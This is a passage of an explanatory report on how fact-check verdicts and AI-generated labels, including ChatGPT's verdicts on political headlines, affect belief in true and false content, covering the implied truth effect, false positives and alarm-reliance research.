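Chatbots also judge whether claims are true, often with a fluent explanation. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how people react to verdicts from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, about 20 true and 20 false political headlines. It called 18 of the false headlines false and was unsure about the other two, but it recognised only three of the true headlines as true, was unsure about 13 and called four false.

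The researchers then showed all 40 headlines to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw ChatGPT's answer beneath every headline, some could click to see it, some saw a human fact-check, and a control group saw only the headlines.

When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them, perhaps because participants read "it is possible" as mild support. Its correct verdicts on the other 18 false headlines did not significantly reduce belief in them. Overall, participants who saw ChatGPT's answers were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones.

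Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18 points, mostly because belief in true headlines rose by almost 16. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it offered little of this benefit. A system that is good at catching falsehoods can still be a poor guide for readers if it can't confirm what is true.

The four wrong verdicts lowered average belief in the 20 true headlines by only about 2.6 points. A platform that tracked average belief in true news might not notice the drop, but the publishers of the four stories would, because it came entirely from their headlines.

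The evidence is weaker from participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. Those who looked were about 17 points less likely than those who didn't to believe a true headline that ChatGPT had called false. But they were also 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false, which the verdicts can hardly explain. People who choose to see the answers probably differ from those who don't, or choose to see them for different headlines.

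GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current chatbots. People may still react to a wrong verdict in much the same way. The reaction could even be stronger today, because people who rarely see a chatbot make a mistake have more reason to trust its next answer.

### How much belief a label removes

These experiments used different scales, but dividing each fall by the range of its scale makes the results roughly comparable. For the ChatGPT verdicts, the figure is the fall in the share of people who believed the headline.

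| Label on a true or genuine item | Evidence | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| General warning of inaccuracies, on an article without errors | 434 US adults | about 15% |
| "False" verdict from ChatGPT, on true headlines | DeVerna and colleagues | 13 points |
| Fake fact-check alleging a deepfake, on a real video | Hameleers and Marquart, pretest | 10% |
| Fake fact-check alleging inaccurate claims, on the same video | Hameleers and Marquart, pretest | 9% |
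| Notice that a system detected AI, on correct science posts | 433 Chinese adults | 5% |
| "Generated by ChatGPT", on a policy article | Wang and colleagues | 4% |
| "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", on human-written headlines | Altay and Gilardi | 2% to 4% |

Labelling an item false or deceptive reduced belief in it by 9% to 15%, while labelling it only as made with AI reduced belief by 2% to 5%. Comparisons across experiments are rough, but Altay and Gilardi found a similar ratio when they tested both kinds of label on the same headlines. A false positive that triggers a "false" or "manipulated" label therefore reduces belief several times as much as one that triggers an "AI-generated" label.

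The same label may also reduce belief in true items more than in false ones, simply because readers start from different levels of belief. Suppose a label halves the odds a reader gives to a headline being true. If the reader thought the headline 60% likely to be true, the odds drop from 3:2 to 3:4 and belief falls to 43%, a loss of 17 points. If the reader thought it only 20% likely, belief falls to 11%, a loss of 9 points. Readers usually find true headlines more believable to begin with, which could help to explain why ChatGPT's wrong verdicts on true headlines had a clear effect and its correct verdicts on false ones did not.

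It was reasonable for participants in the ChatGPT experiment to lose some belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false, because they couldn't know which verdicts were wrong and the verdicts were informative on the whole. ChatGPT called 90% of the false headlines false, but also 20% of the true ones, so a "false" verdict divided the odds that a headline was true by 4.5. A reader who began at 60% belief and gave the verdict its full weight would have dropped to 25%. The measured fall was only 13 points, which suggests that participants discounted the verdict.

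That full weight was right only for a set in which half the headlines were false. If only 2% were false, as in the earlier example, a reader who knew this would still be about 92% confident that a headline was true after ChatGPT had called it false. Readers who ignore how rare false headlines are would doubt far too much true news.

### Does doubt about an item change opinions?

People can lose faith in a video or article without changing their minds about its subject. Hameleers and Marquart found that neither accusation significantly affected participants' support for the Green Deal, either immediately or three days later. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Britain. The ChatGPT label made people rate the article as less accurate and slightly reduced their interest in learning more about basic income, but it barely changed their support for the policy.

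These results are weaker than they look, because the labels had nothing to undo if the video and the article persuaded nobody. Everyone in the Dutch experiment watched the video, everyone in the British one read the article, and neither team measured support beforehand, so the experiments can't show whether either item persuaded anyone. Views on climate policy in particular were probably already settled, since support for the Green Deal closely followed how urgent participants thought climate change was.

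Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* by measuring opinions before and after the message. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views so that the messages had a fair chance of changing opinions.

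The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Almost 95% of the people in the AI group believed the label, yet the message changed their opinions about as much as it changed those of people who saw no label (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The AI group moved about one point less than people who thought a human expert was the author, a difference that could easily be chance. Only older participants reacted noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human one.

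Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on judgements of accuracy, which seems to contradict the American and British experiments on news. The wording may explain the difference, because "expert AI model" discloses the use of AI but also suggests that the model is good. Sample size may matter too. Gallegos and colleagues planned their survey to detect a three-point difference in persuasion between the AI and human labels, and the accuracy penalties in the other experiments were only about that large. They could therefore have missed a small loss of perceived accuracy, though not a large loss of persuasive power.

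Other research on AI authorship gives mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought its source less competent, but they were just as willing to follow it. The results differ partly because researchers measure different things. People may call a message unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues recommend measuring opinions directly.

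Some disagreement remains. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations weakened belief in the theories, especially when participants thought they were talking to a human. The review also reports that Ji and Zhang found that the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Trust in the speaker may matter more in conversations and corrections than in a short written case for a policy.

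The messages that Gallegos and colleagues used were arguments, and a reader can judge a reason for paying student-athletes without knowing whether it came from a professor or a machine. A photograph or recording used as evidence, however, supports a claim only if it is authentic. Timmermans's video was also mostly argument, since he spoke in general terms about the need for Europeans to act together on climate change. None of these tests of opinion used an item whose value as evidence depended entirely on its being real, such as footage of a crime.

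Simple probability suggests that doubt about a clip would carry over much more directly to belief in the event in such a case. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a police officer struck a protester, and then sees a clip of it that she is 95% sure is authentic. If the clip is authentic, the event happened, and if it is not, she returns to her original 20%. Her belief in the event is therefore 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 96%. If a mistaken label cuts her trust in the clip by ten points, to 85%, her belief in the event falls by eight points, to 88%.

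If she also has a second, independent recording and is 95% sure it is authentic, she will still be more than 99% sure that the event took place, despite the label on the first clip. Mistaken labels should therefore change opinions most when the labelled item is the only evidence.

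## What does labelling some items do to trust in the items left unlabelled?

Platforms label only some of the fakes that users post. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026) collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "storm". In a sample of 400 posts, they found 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated material that could pass for authentic. The platforms had labelled 14 of them. The other 29 had no label, like most genuine posts.

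Viewers may take a missing label as a sign that an item is genuine. Researchers call the resulting rise in belief the implied truth effect when the labels warn about false claims, and the implied authenticity effect when they are AI labels. The effect is partly beneficial because it raises belief in unlabelled genuine items as well as in unlabelled fakes.

### What a missing label is worth

Write *p* for the base rate, *c* for coverage (the share of all fakes that get a label) and *f* for the false-positive rate. Unlabelled fakes then make up *p*(1 − *c*) of all items, and unlabelled genuine items make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, the chance that an unlabelled item is fake is

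P(fake | unlabelled) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 items are fake, and a platform labels half of the fakes and 5% of the genuine items as fake. It labels 150 fakes and 35 genuine items. The remaining 815 items include 150 fakes, so an unlabelled item has an 18% chance of being fake, down from 30% before labelling. A labelled item has a 19% chance of being genuine, since 35 of the 185 labels are wrong.

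A reader who knows these figures should therefore trust unlabelled items more. Before the labels appear, she is 70% confident that any given item is genuine. Afterwards, she is 82% confident in each of the 815 unlabelled items and 19% confident in each of the 185 labelled ones. Her average confidence across all 1,000 items is still 70%.

This change helps her overall. On average, her confidence in genuine items rises from 70% to 78%, and her confidence in fakes falls from 70% to 50%. But she also becomes 12 percentage points more confident in each of the 150 fakes the platform missed, and 51 points less confident in each of the 35 genuine items it wrongly labelled.

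Wrong labels mostly harm the items that carry them. If the false-positive rate in this example rose from 5% to 20%, nearly half of the labelled items would be genuine, but the chance that an unlabelled item was fake would rise only from 18% to 21%.

### Why theory doesn't settle the direction

Real readers have to guess *p*, *c* and *f*, and the formula gives very different answers for different guesses. The table assumes throughout that the false-positive rate is 5% and that the reader thought 30% of items were fake before she saw any labels.

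| What she assumes after seeing labels | Chance she gives an unlabelled item of being fake |
|---|---|
| 30% of items are fake, and the platform labels half of the fakes | 18% |
| 30% are fake, and the platform labels 90% of them | 4% |
| 45% are fake, and the platform labels half of them | 30% |
| 50% are fake, and the platform labels half of them | 34% |

If the true figures are those in the first row, a reader who assumes 90% coverage trusts unlabelled items far too much. A reader who infers from the labels that half of everything is fake trusts unlabelled items less than she did before, while one who raises her estimate of the share of fakes to 45% trusts them as much as before. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether labels will raise or lower trust in unlabelled items, because that depends on what people infer about how common fakes are.

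A reader scrolling through a feed can see what share of items carry labels, which is 18.5% in the example, but not how many fakes the platform missed. If she assumes 90% coverage, that share implies that 16% of all items are fake, and 2% of the unlabelled ones. If she assumes 25% coverage, it implies that about two-thirds of all items are fake, and 62% of the unlabelled ones.

On real platforms, coverage is low and uneven. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the four platforms labelled about 20% to 50% of the AI-generated posts and deepfakes in their high-risk searches, although they had few posts from each platform. When they uploaded AI-generated files that still carried standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled only 61% of them. If the sample of 400 posts were a whole feed, 11% of the items would be deepfakes, and an unlabelled item would still have about an 8% chance of being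 one. A reader who assumed that platforms labelled 90% of deepfakes would put that chance at about 1%.

About 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, where they are easy to miss, so many viewers would think those posts were unlabelled.

The false-positive rate is harder still to estimate. Five posts in the audit carried a platform's AI label although the trained coders, after a long look, had found no clear sign of manipulation. The platforms may have wrongly labelled five genuine posts, or the posts may have been fakes that the coders missed.

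### Warnings on false headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it in two experiments with 6,839 people. They began with a formal model of a reader who has beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. Using Bayes' rule, they showed that this reader will believe a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't, whatever her starting beliefs.

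Their model is a version of the formula above. If a reader thinks that fact-checkers have checked half of all headlines and get one check in ten wrong, then *c* is 45% and *f* is 5%. As long as she thinks the checkers are right more often than wrong, *c* is greater than *f*, so the model predicts that a missing warning always makes her trust a headline more. This assumes that the warnings don't change her view of how common false headlines are.

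In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, rated the accuracy of 24 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half of the headlines were true. A control group saw no warnings. For the other group, the researchers tagged six of the 12 false headlines "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the wording Facebook used at the time.

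The tag lowered participants' belief in a false headline by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the group that saw warnings, belief in untagged headlines rose by 0.011. It rose about as much for true headlines as for false ones, so the missing tag did not help participants tell the two apart.

The average rating across all 24 headlines was 0.375 in both groups. Belief in six headlines fell, and belief in the other 18 rose slightly, by the same total amount. The formula predicts this when readers don't change their view of how common fakes are.

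Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants didn't notice the tag or didn't understand it. The researchers asked some of those who had seen warnings what a missing tag meant, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

### What "verified" tags change

If the effect arises because readers can't tell whether anyone has checked an untagged headline, tagging verified headlines too should remove the effect. A missing tag would then mean only that nobody had checked the headline, and would count neither for nor against it.

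Pennycook and colleagues tested this in February 2019 with 1,568 people who said they were willing to share political content on social media. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The researchers told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained what the stamps meant. One group saw no stamps. A second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true ones.

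| Share of headlines that participants would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When some headlines were stamped "FALSE" and none "TRUE", sharing of the unstamped headlines increased, slightly more for false headlines than for true ones. This implied truth effect was about as large as the effect of stamping a headline "TRUE". Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the increase, as the model had predicted.

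Participants' inferences fit this explanation. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that Snopes had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw both stamps. This inference was reasonable, because under the scheme that the researchers had described, Snopes had checked and cleared 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines. It misled participants only about the four false headlines that Snopes had not checked.

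The "TRUE" stamps had a larger effect than the model predicted. Participants who saw them were less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, and willingness to share unstamped true headlines was more than five points lower. Sharing also depends on reputation, so people may have avoided posting headlines that their friends could see had no stamp.

That side effect could be much larger outside the experiment, where the researchers stamped equal shares of the true and false headlines, so a missing stamp carried no information. If *v* is the share of genuine items with a "verified" mark, and fakes never get one, then the chance that an unmarked item is fake is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)]. Suppose that 30% of items are fake (*p* = 0.3), the platform labels half of the fakes (*c* = 0.5), and 75% of genuine items carry a verified mark (*v* = 0.75). An item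 with neither a label nor a verified mark then has a 46% chance of being fake. A photographer whose camera didn't support the verified mark would face more doubt than if the mark didn't exist.

### AI labels and images

A missing AI label is, in principle, weaker evidence that an item is true than a missing fact-check warning, but viewers may treat the two alike. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each saw 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs, and six showed images that fact-checkers at the news agency dpa had identified as generated or altered, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

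One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, the researchers randomly chose three of the six fake images and labelled them "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then said whether the event pictured in each post had really happened.

Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for the "AI-generated" label was 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This increase was about a fifth as large as the drop in belief in the labelled images, compared with a third in the headline experiment.

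In total, each participant's belief in the three labelled images fell by about 0.28 and their belief in the other nine rose by about 0.17, offsetting roughly 60% of the loss. The labels may also have made people slightly more suspicious of everything, or the shortfall may be chance, since the confidence interval is wide enough for the gain to match the loss.

Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and belief in unlabelled fakes rose by 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two gains was also not significant, so the experiment does not show that the labels helped viewers tell real photographs from unlabelled fakes.

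Pawelczyk and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, but the spillover they found was about two points. Experiments that are small for the effect they measure tend to exaggerate it when they detect it.

The paper may also have understated the effect. The images appeared in random order, so on average a quarter of the unlabelled ones came before a participant had seen any label. The paper describes its exposed group in one place as everyone who saw a label at some point, and in another as those who had already seen one. If the analysis used the first definition, the effect on images that followed a label would be about a third larger, at 0.025.

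*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* gives stronger support for the direction of the effect. It reports two survey experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 respondents in total. When only some of the AI-generated images carried labels, respondents judged the unlabelled content to be more authentic, so partial labelling can raise trust in unlabelled fakes. The labels also made respondents less likely to believe posts that paired an AI-generated image with a true claim, and less willing to share them.

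Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found a much smaller effect. In the second of their two online experiments, people saw labelled synthetic images and then judged unlabelled synthetic ones. The labels had almost no overall effect on whether people thought a human had made the unlabelled images. The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancelled out, because the labels implied that unlabelled images were more authentic but also made people more sceptical.

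These two effects correspond to different terms of the formula. People who assume that the platform would have labelled a fake are relying on a belief about *c*, while people who become more sceptical are raising their estimate of *p*. In the example with 30% fakes, the effects would cancel if the labels persuaded a reader that 45% of items were fake. The near-zero total is more certain than its split into the two effects, because researchers can assign labels at random but not scepticism. Separating the effects therefore requires further assumptions.

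### Why the results differ

The experiments measured trust in different kinds of unlabelled item. Sanderson and colleagues looked only at unlabelled synthetic images. The German experiment also found no significant rise in trust for those images, so the two results are compatible. Its clearer gain was for real photographs. Labels may prompt people to look for signs of AI, which they will sometimes find in a synthetic picture and seldom in a real one. A false headline has no such visual signs, which could explain why untagged false headlines gained as much trust as true ones. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

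The studies also asked different questions. Sanderson and colleagues asked who had made an image, Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event had happened, and Pennycook and colleagues asked whether a headline was accurate or worth sharing. People who see several AI labels learn that AI images are common, which affects their judgement of who made the next one. They learn less about whether the events in the other pictures took place. In Sanderson and colleagues' first experiment, labels strongly affected judgements about who had made an image but had no effect on whether people thought its content was true.

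The experiments also differed in how many fakes they labelled and how visible the labels were. In the accuracy experiment with headlines and in the German experiment, half of the fakes carried a label, and participants were not told this. In the sharing experiment, 75% of the fakes carried a large red stamp, and participants knew how the stamps worked. The direct effect and the spillover were both much larger in the sharing experiment, although part of the difference may be because participants were asked about sharing rather than accuracy.

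Sample size probably explains some of the disagreement. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover when they labelled only half of their AI-written headlines, but they had about 400 people in each group. They could have missed a gain as large as the one in the 2017 headline experiment, which would have been about a twentieth of a point on their six-point scale. The effect seems real but small, and is easier to detect with thousands of participants.

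### How much coverage is enough?

Pennycook and colleagues calculated that warnings would increase average belief in false headlines if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of them, because the small gain in belief for the many untagged headlines would outweigh the loss for the tagged ones. The sharing experiment supports that figure. Stamped false headlines lost 13.7 points and unstamped ones gained 6.4, so the two effects cancel out when 32% of false headlines are stamped. For accuracy ratings, they cancel out at about 26%.

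The same calculation for the German experiment gives a threshold of about 17%, or 11% if the gain for unlabelled fakes was only 0.011. The platforms in the 2026 audit labelled 33% of the deepfakes in high-risk searches, so by this measure their labels reduce average belief in deepfakes. The margin above the threshold is smaller on platforms that label closer to 20%.

These thresholds assume that the spillover stays the same when coverage falls. It probably shrinks, because people who know a platform misses most fakes have less reason to trust an unlabelled item. In the example with 30% fakes, a well-informed reader's trust in unlabelled items rises by 3.5 points at 20% coverage, 12 points at 50% and 26 points at 90%. As coverage improves, each missed fake becomes more believable, but fewer remain. Out of 1,000 items, 240 unlabelled fakes would gain 3.5 points of trust at 20% coverage, 150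 would gain 12 points at 50%, and 30 would gain 26 points at 90%. The total gain is largest at around 50% coverage.

The danger is greater when people overestimate coverage. In the same example, a reader who assumed 90% coverage when the true figure was 50% would be 96% confident that each of the 150 missed fakes was genuine, instead of 82%.

Coverage also varies over time. A leaked email showed that in 2017 Facebook took more than three days to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. During those days, when many people form their first impression of a story, the warnings on other articles would have made the untagged one more believable.

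Many falsehoods never qualify for a label. Pennycook and colleagues give the examples of heavily slanted accounts of real events and conspiracy theories assembled from true facts. AI labels also don't cover real photographs with false captions. If AI-generated material makes up a quarter of false posts, as it does in Full Fact's caseload, and platforms label a third of it, then only about 8% of all false posts carry a label, which is below the 17% threshold from the German experiment. AI labels could therefore raise average belief in false posts, if people treat a missing AI label as a sign that a post is true. The German participants seem to have done something like this, because they answered a question about whether events had happened. But all of their unlabelled fakes were manipulated images, and nobody has yet shown that a real picture with a false caption gains belief in the same way.

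All of these thresholds leave out the benefit to genuine items, which are the majority on most platforms. In the German experiment, belief in the real photographs rose by 0.024, while average belief in the six fakes, labelled and unlabelled together, fell by about 0.04. The labels therefore widened the gap in belief between real and fake images by about 0.06, more than a third of which came from increased trust in the real photographs.

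That benefit comes from experiments in which the labels were almost always right. Pennycook and colleagues never tagged a true headline as false. Pawelczyk and colleagues never labelled a real photograph, although one of their fakes, a picture of Greta Thunberg with altered words on her sign, may have been made with ordinary editing software, not AI. The authenticity results in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also come from labels on AI-generated images. Sanderson and colleagues seem to have labelled some real images in their first experiment, because they report that labels reduced perceived human involvement whether or not AI had made the image. But they tested spillover with labels on synthetic images only.

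In the formula, a 5% false-positive rate hardly changes how informative a missing label is, but people who notice a wrong label may react more strongly than the formula implies. A viewer who sees an "AI-generated" label on a photograph she took herself could decide that the platform labels pictures almost at random, and she would then learn nothing from a missing label.

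## Do people stop relying on labels that make mistakes?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people said they would lose trust in a label that made mistakes, but didn't behave that way when tested.

The researchers first held five online focus groups with 18 people from the United States and eight European countries. A few participants were surprised that a genuine photograph could be wrongly labelled. Half worried more about AI images going unlabelled. Some of them reasoned that people can catch a wrong label on a real photograph because they know about the event or can find other pictures of it. One group disagreed, fearing that labels on historic photographs could make people question the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

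Many participants said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw mislabelled images. Some could tolerate an occasional mistake, while others wanted "zero error". A few said they would also start to doubt the newspaper or institution that had posted the image. Most participants still wanted labels.

### An experiment in which a third of the labels were wrong

In April 2025 the researchers showed 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union 24 simulated social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. There were six posts for each combination of picture (real photograph or AI image) and claim (true or false). Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

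A control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images and no others. A third group saw labelling errors on two posts in each set of six. In total, four real photographs carried the label and four AI images didn't. The researchers told both labelled groups that the platform used a system to label images that might be AI-generated.

The analysis separated two things that a simple score mixes together. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Response bias, or *c*, measures a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Suppose one person believes 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and another believes 50% of true claims and 15% of false ones. The second person is more suspicious, but both have a d′ of about 1.0, so they are about equally good at telling the claims apart.

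The calculation uses the share of true claims a person believes, *H*, and the share of false claims they believe, *F*. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formulas are d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell true from false, and a positive *c* means they lean towards disbelief.

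Average d′ was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two labelled groups combined. The difference was tiny and barely reached statistical significance (*p* = .046). A person with no bias would judge about 59% of a balanced set of claims correctly with a d′ of 0.47, and 58% with a d′ of 0.41. Labels therefore didn't help people judge claims and may have done slight harm.

The four kinds of post show how this happened.

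| Post | Judgements with labels, compared with none | Judgements with faulty labels, compared with correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More accurate | Less accurate |
| AI image, true claim | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Real photograph, false claim | Less accurate | No clear difference |
| Real photograph, true claim | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Participants treated the label as a sign that a claim was false. They also treated its absence as a sign that a claim was true, at least for false claims with real photographs. This helped them reject false claims with AI images, but it also made them reject true claims with AI images and accept false claims with real photographs. The label couldn't have improved their judgement overall, because exactly half of the labelled posts made true claims.

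The survey doesn't show that labels made people more sceptical in general, since response bias was about the same with and without them. It therefore doesn't support Höltervennhoff's suggestion, quoted in Koltermann's *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (2026), that "AI labels generally trigger skepticism". All groups leaned towards disbelief, with an average response bias (*c*) of 0.47. Someone with that bias and the control group's ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones.

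Participants kept relying on labels when a third of them were wrong. When an AI image was missing its label, they were more inclined to believe its claim, whether the claim was true or false. The two labelled groups had about the same sensitivity (d′), bias and confidence.

The result for wrongly labelled real photographs is much less certain. The differences were in the expected direction, but neither was significant (*p* = .18 for true claims and .26 for false ones). Höltervennhoff and colleagues think this may be because each participant saw only two such photographs with true claims and two with false ones. If a wrong label lowered belief by three points, as in some of the headline experiments, labelling a third of the photographs would move the group's average by one point. With about 2,700 judgements per group, chance easily produces a difference of that size.

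The small number of posts may not fully explain the result, because the same number of missing labels on AI images did make a clear difference. Wrong labels on real photographs may have mattered less, and they may also have done harm that the survey didn't measure. For one post, the survey asked whether somebody had tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington. A participant who trusted the label could decide that the photograph was fake and still believe that the arson had happened.

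### What people said and what they did

After the 24 posts, most participants agreed that users lose trust in a labelling system once they learn of its mistakes, even rare ones. Nearly half (47.5%) thought missing labels and wrong labels were equally bad, while 33.6% thought missing labels were worse and 17.4% thought wrong labels were worse. Yet 75.7% wanted such labels on real platforms.

These opinions needn't contradict the behaviour, because they concern mistakes that people know about. The survey gave participants no way to check a label, and their reports suggest that few recognised the mistakes. In the group with faulty labels, 52.8% had the impression that some real photographs were wrongly labelled, compared with 48.9% in the group whose labels were all correct. For the impression that some AI images were unlabelled, the figures were 72% and 67.3%. These gaps are only four or five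 percentage points, and with about 450 people in each group they could be due to chance. The questions were also leading, as the researchers admit.

The experiment shows that people keep using labels whose mistakes they mostly can't identify. It provides much less evidence about what they would do after noticing a mistake. About half of the people who saw perfect labels still suspected that the labels had marked real photographs as fake, so a platform could lose trust over mistakes it never made.

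Viewers often can't tell when a label is wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that labeled both real and AI-generated faces, and concludes that viewers had no reliable way to reject an incorrect label. A wrong label therefore leaves them worse informed than no label would.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers have studied for decades how people respond to cockpit and control-room alarms that make mistakes. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. For labels, compliance means doubting a labelled item and reliance means trusting an unlabelled one.

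In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses reliance. In the earlier example with 30% fakes, extra wrong labels made a label much less informative but hardly changed what a missing label meant. A sensible viewer would therefore pay less attention to the labels but keep trusting unlabelled items almost as much as before.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student completed 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure.

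One group of students worked without help, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had answered correctly.

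Misses had the effects the theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed failures steered worse, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. But they responded to a real alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds).

False alarms did more damage, reducing both compliance and reliance. Students who had heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure after an alarm, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm. They were also worse at recognising failures, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03. They steered worse even before any alarm had sounded, although their alarm never missed a failure.

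Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The alarm's constant interruptions may have drained students' attention. Students may also have checked the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, which would have been sensible when the alarm sounded on 72 of 80 trials, although checking early didn't make them faster. The most relevant explanation for labels is that people easily notice a false alarm, because the alarm sounds and nothing is wrong, but may not notice a miss. They may then conclude that the system is generally bad, without considering which kind of mistake it makes.

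The experiment had only eight people in each group, and the researchers excluded one of them. Other experiments have found that misses can also reduce compliance a little. That would fit the idea that people form one overall impression of a system, but it would also mean that false alarms aren't the only errors that affect how people respond both when the system raises an alarm and when it doesn't.

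For labels, unlike fire alarms, misses are probably easier to notice than false positives. People recognise a false fire alarm when they find no fire, but someone who sees a wrong label on a stranger's photograph can't tell from the picture that it is genuine. A missing label is much easier to notice when an AI image has garbled lettering or an extra finger. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, more people thought they had seen missing labels than wrong ones, in both labelled groups. Viewers who lose trust in a labelling system may therefore do so mainly because of the fakes it misses, even if its false positives do more harm to the people affected.

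Alarms can also influence people who know that they are useless. In the earlier experiment that suggested the distinction, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light. They adjusted only partly to how informative the light was, and kept responding to a worthless one until the end of the experiment. The light was hardest to ignore when it was built into the display they had to judge, much as labels are when platforms print them over a picture.

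### Does a false tornado warning make people ignore the next one?

Weather warnings are a real-world test of whether people stop relying on alerts that are often wrong. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will make the public stop responding (the "cry wolf" effect), but the evidence for this is mixed.

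Some of the strongest evidence comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings had proved false. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But casualties are an indirect measure, because the records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

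In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of severe weather in their county, what they had done after the warning. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. In the statistical model, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking protective action.

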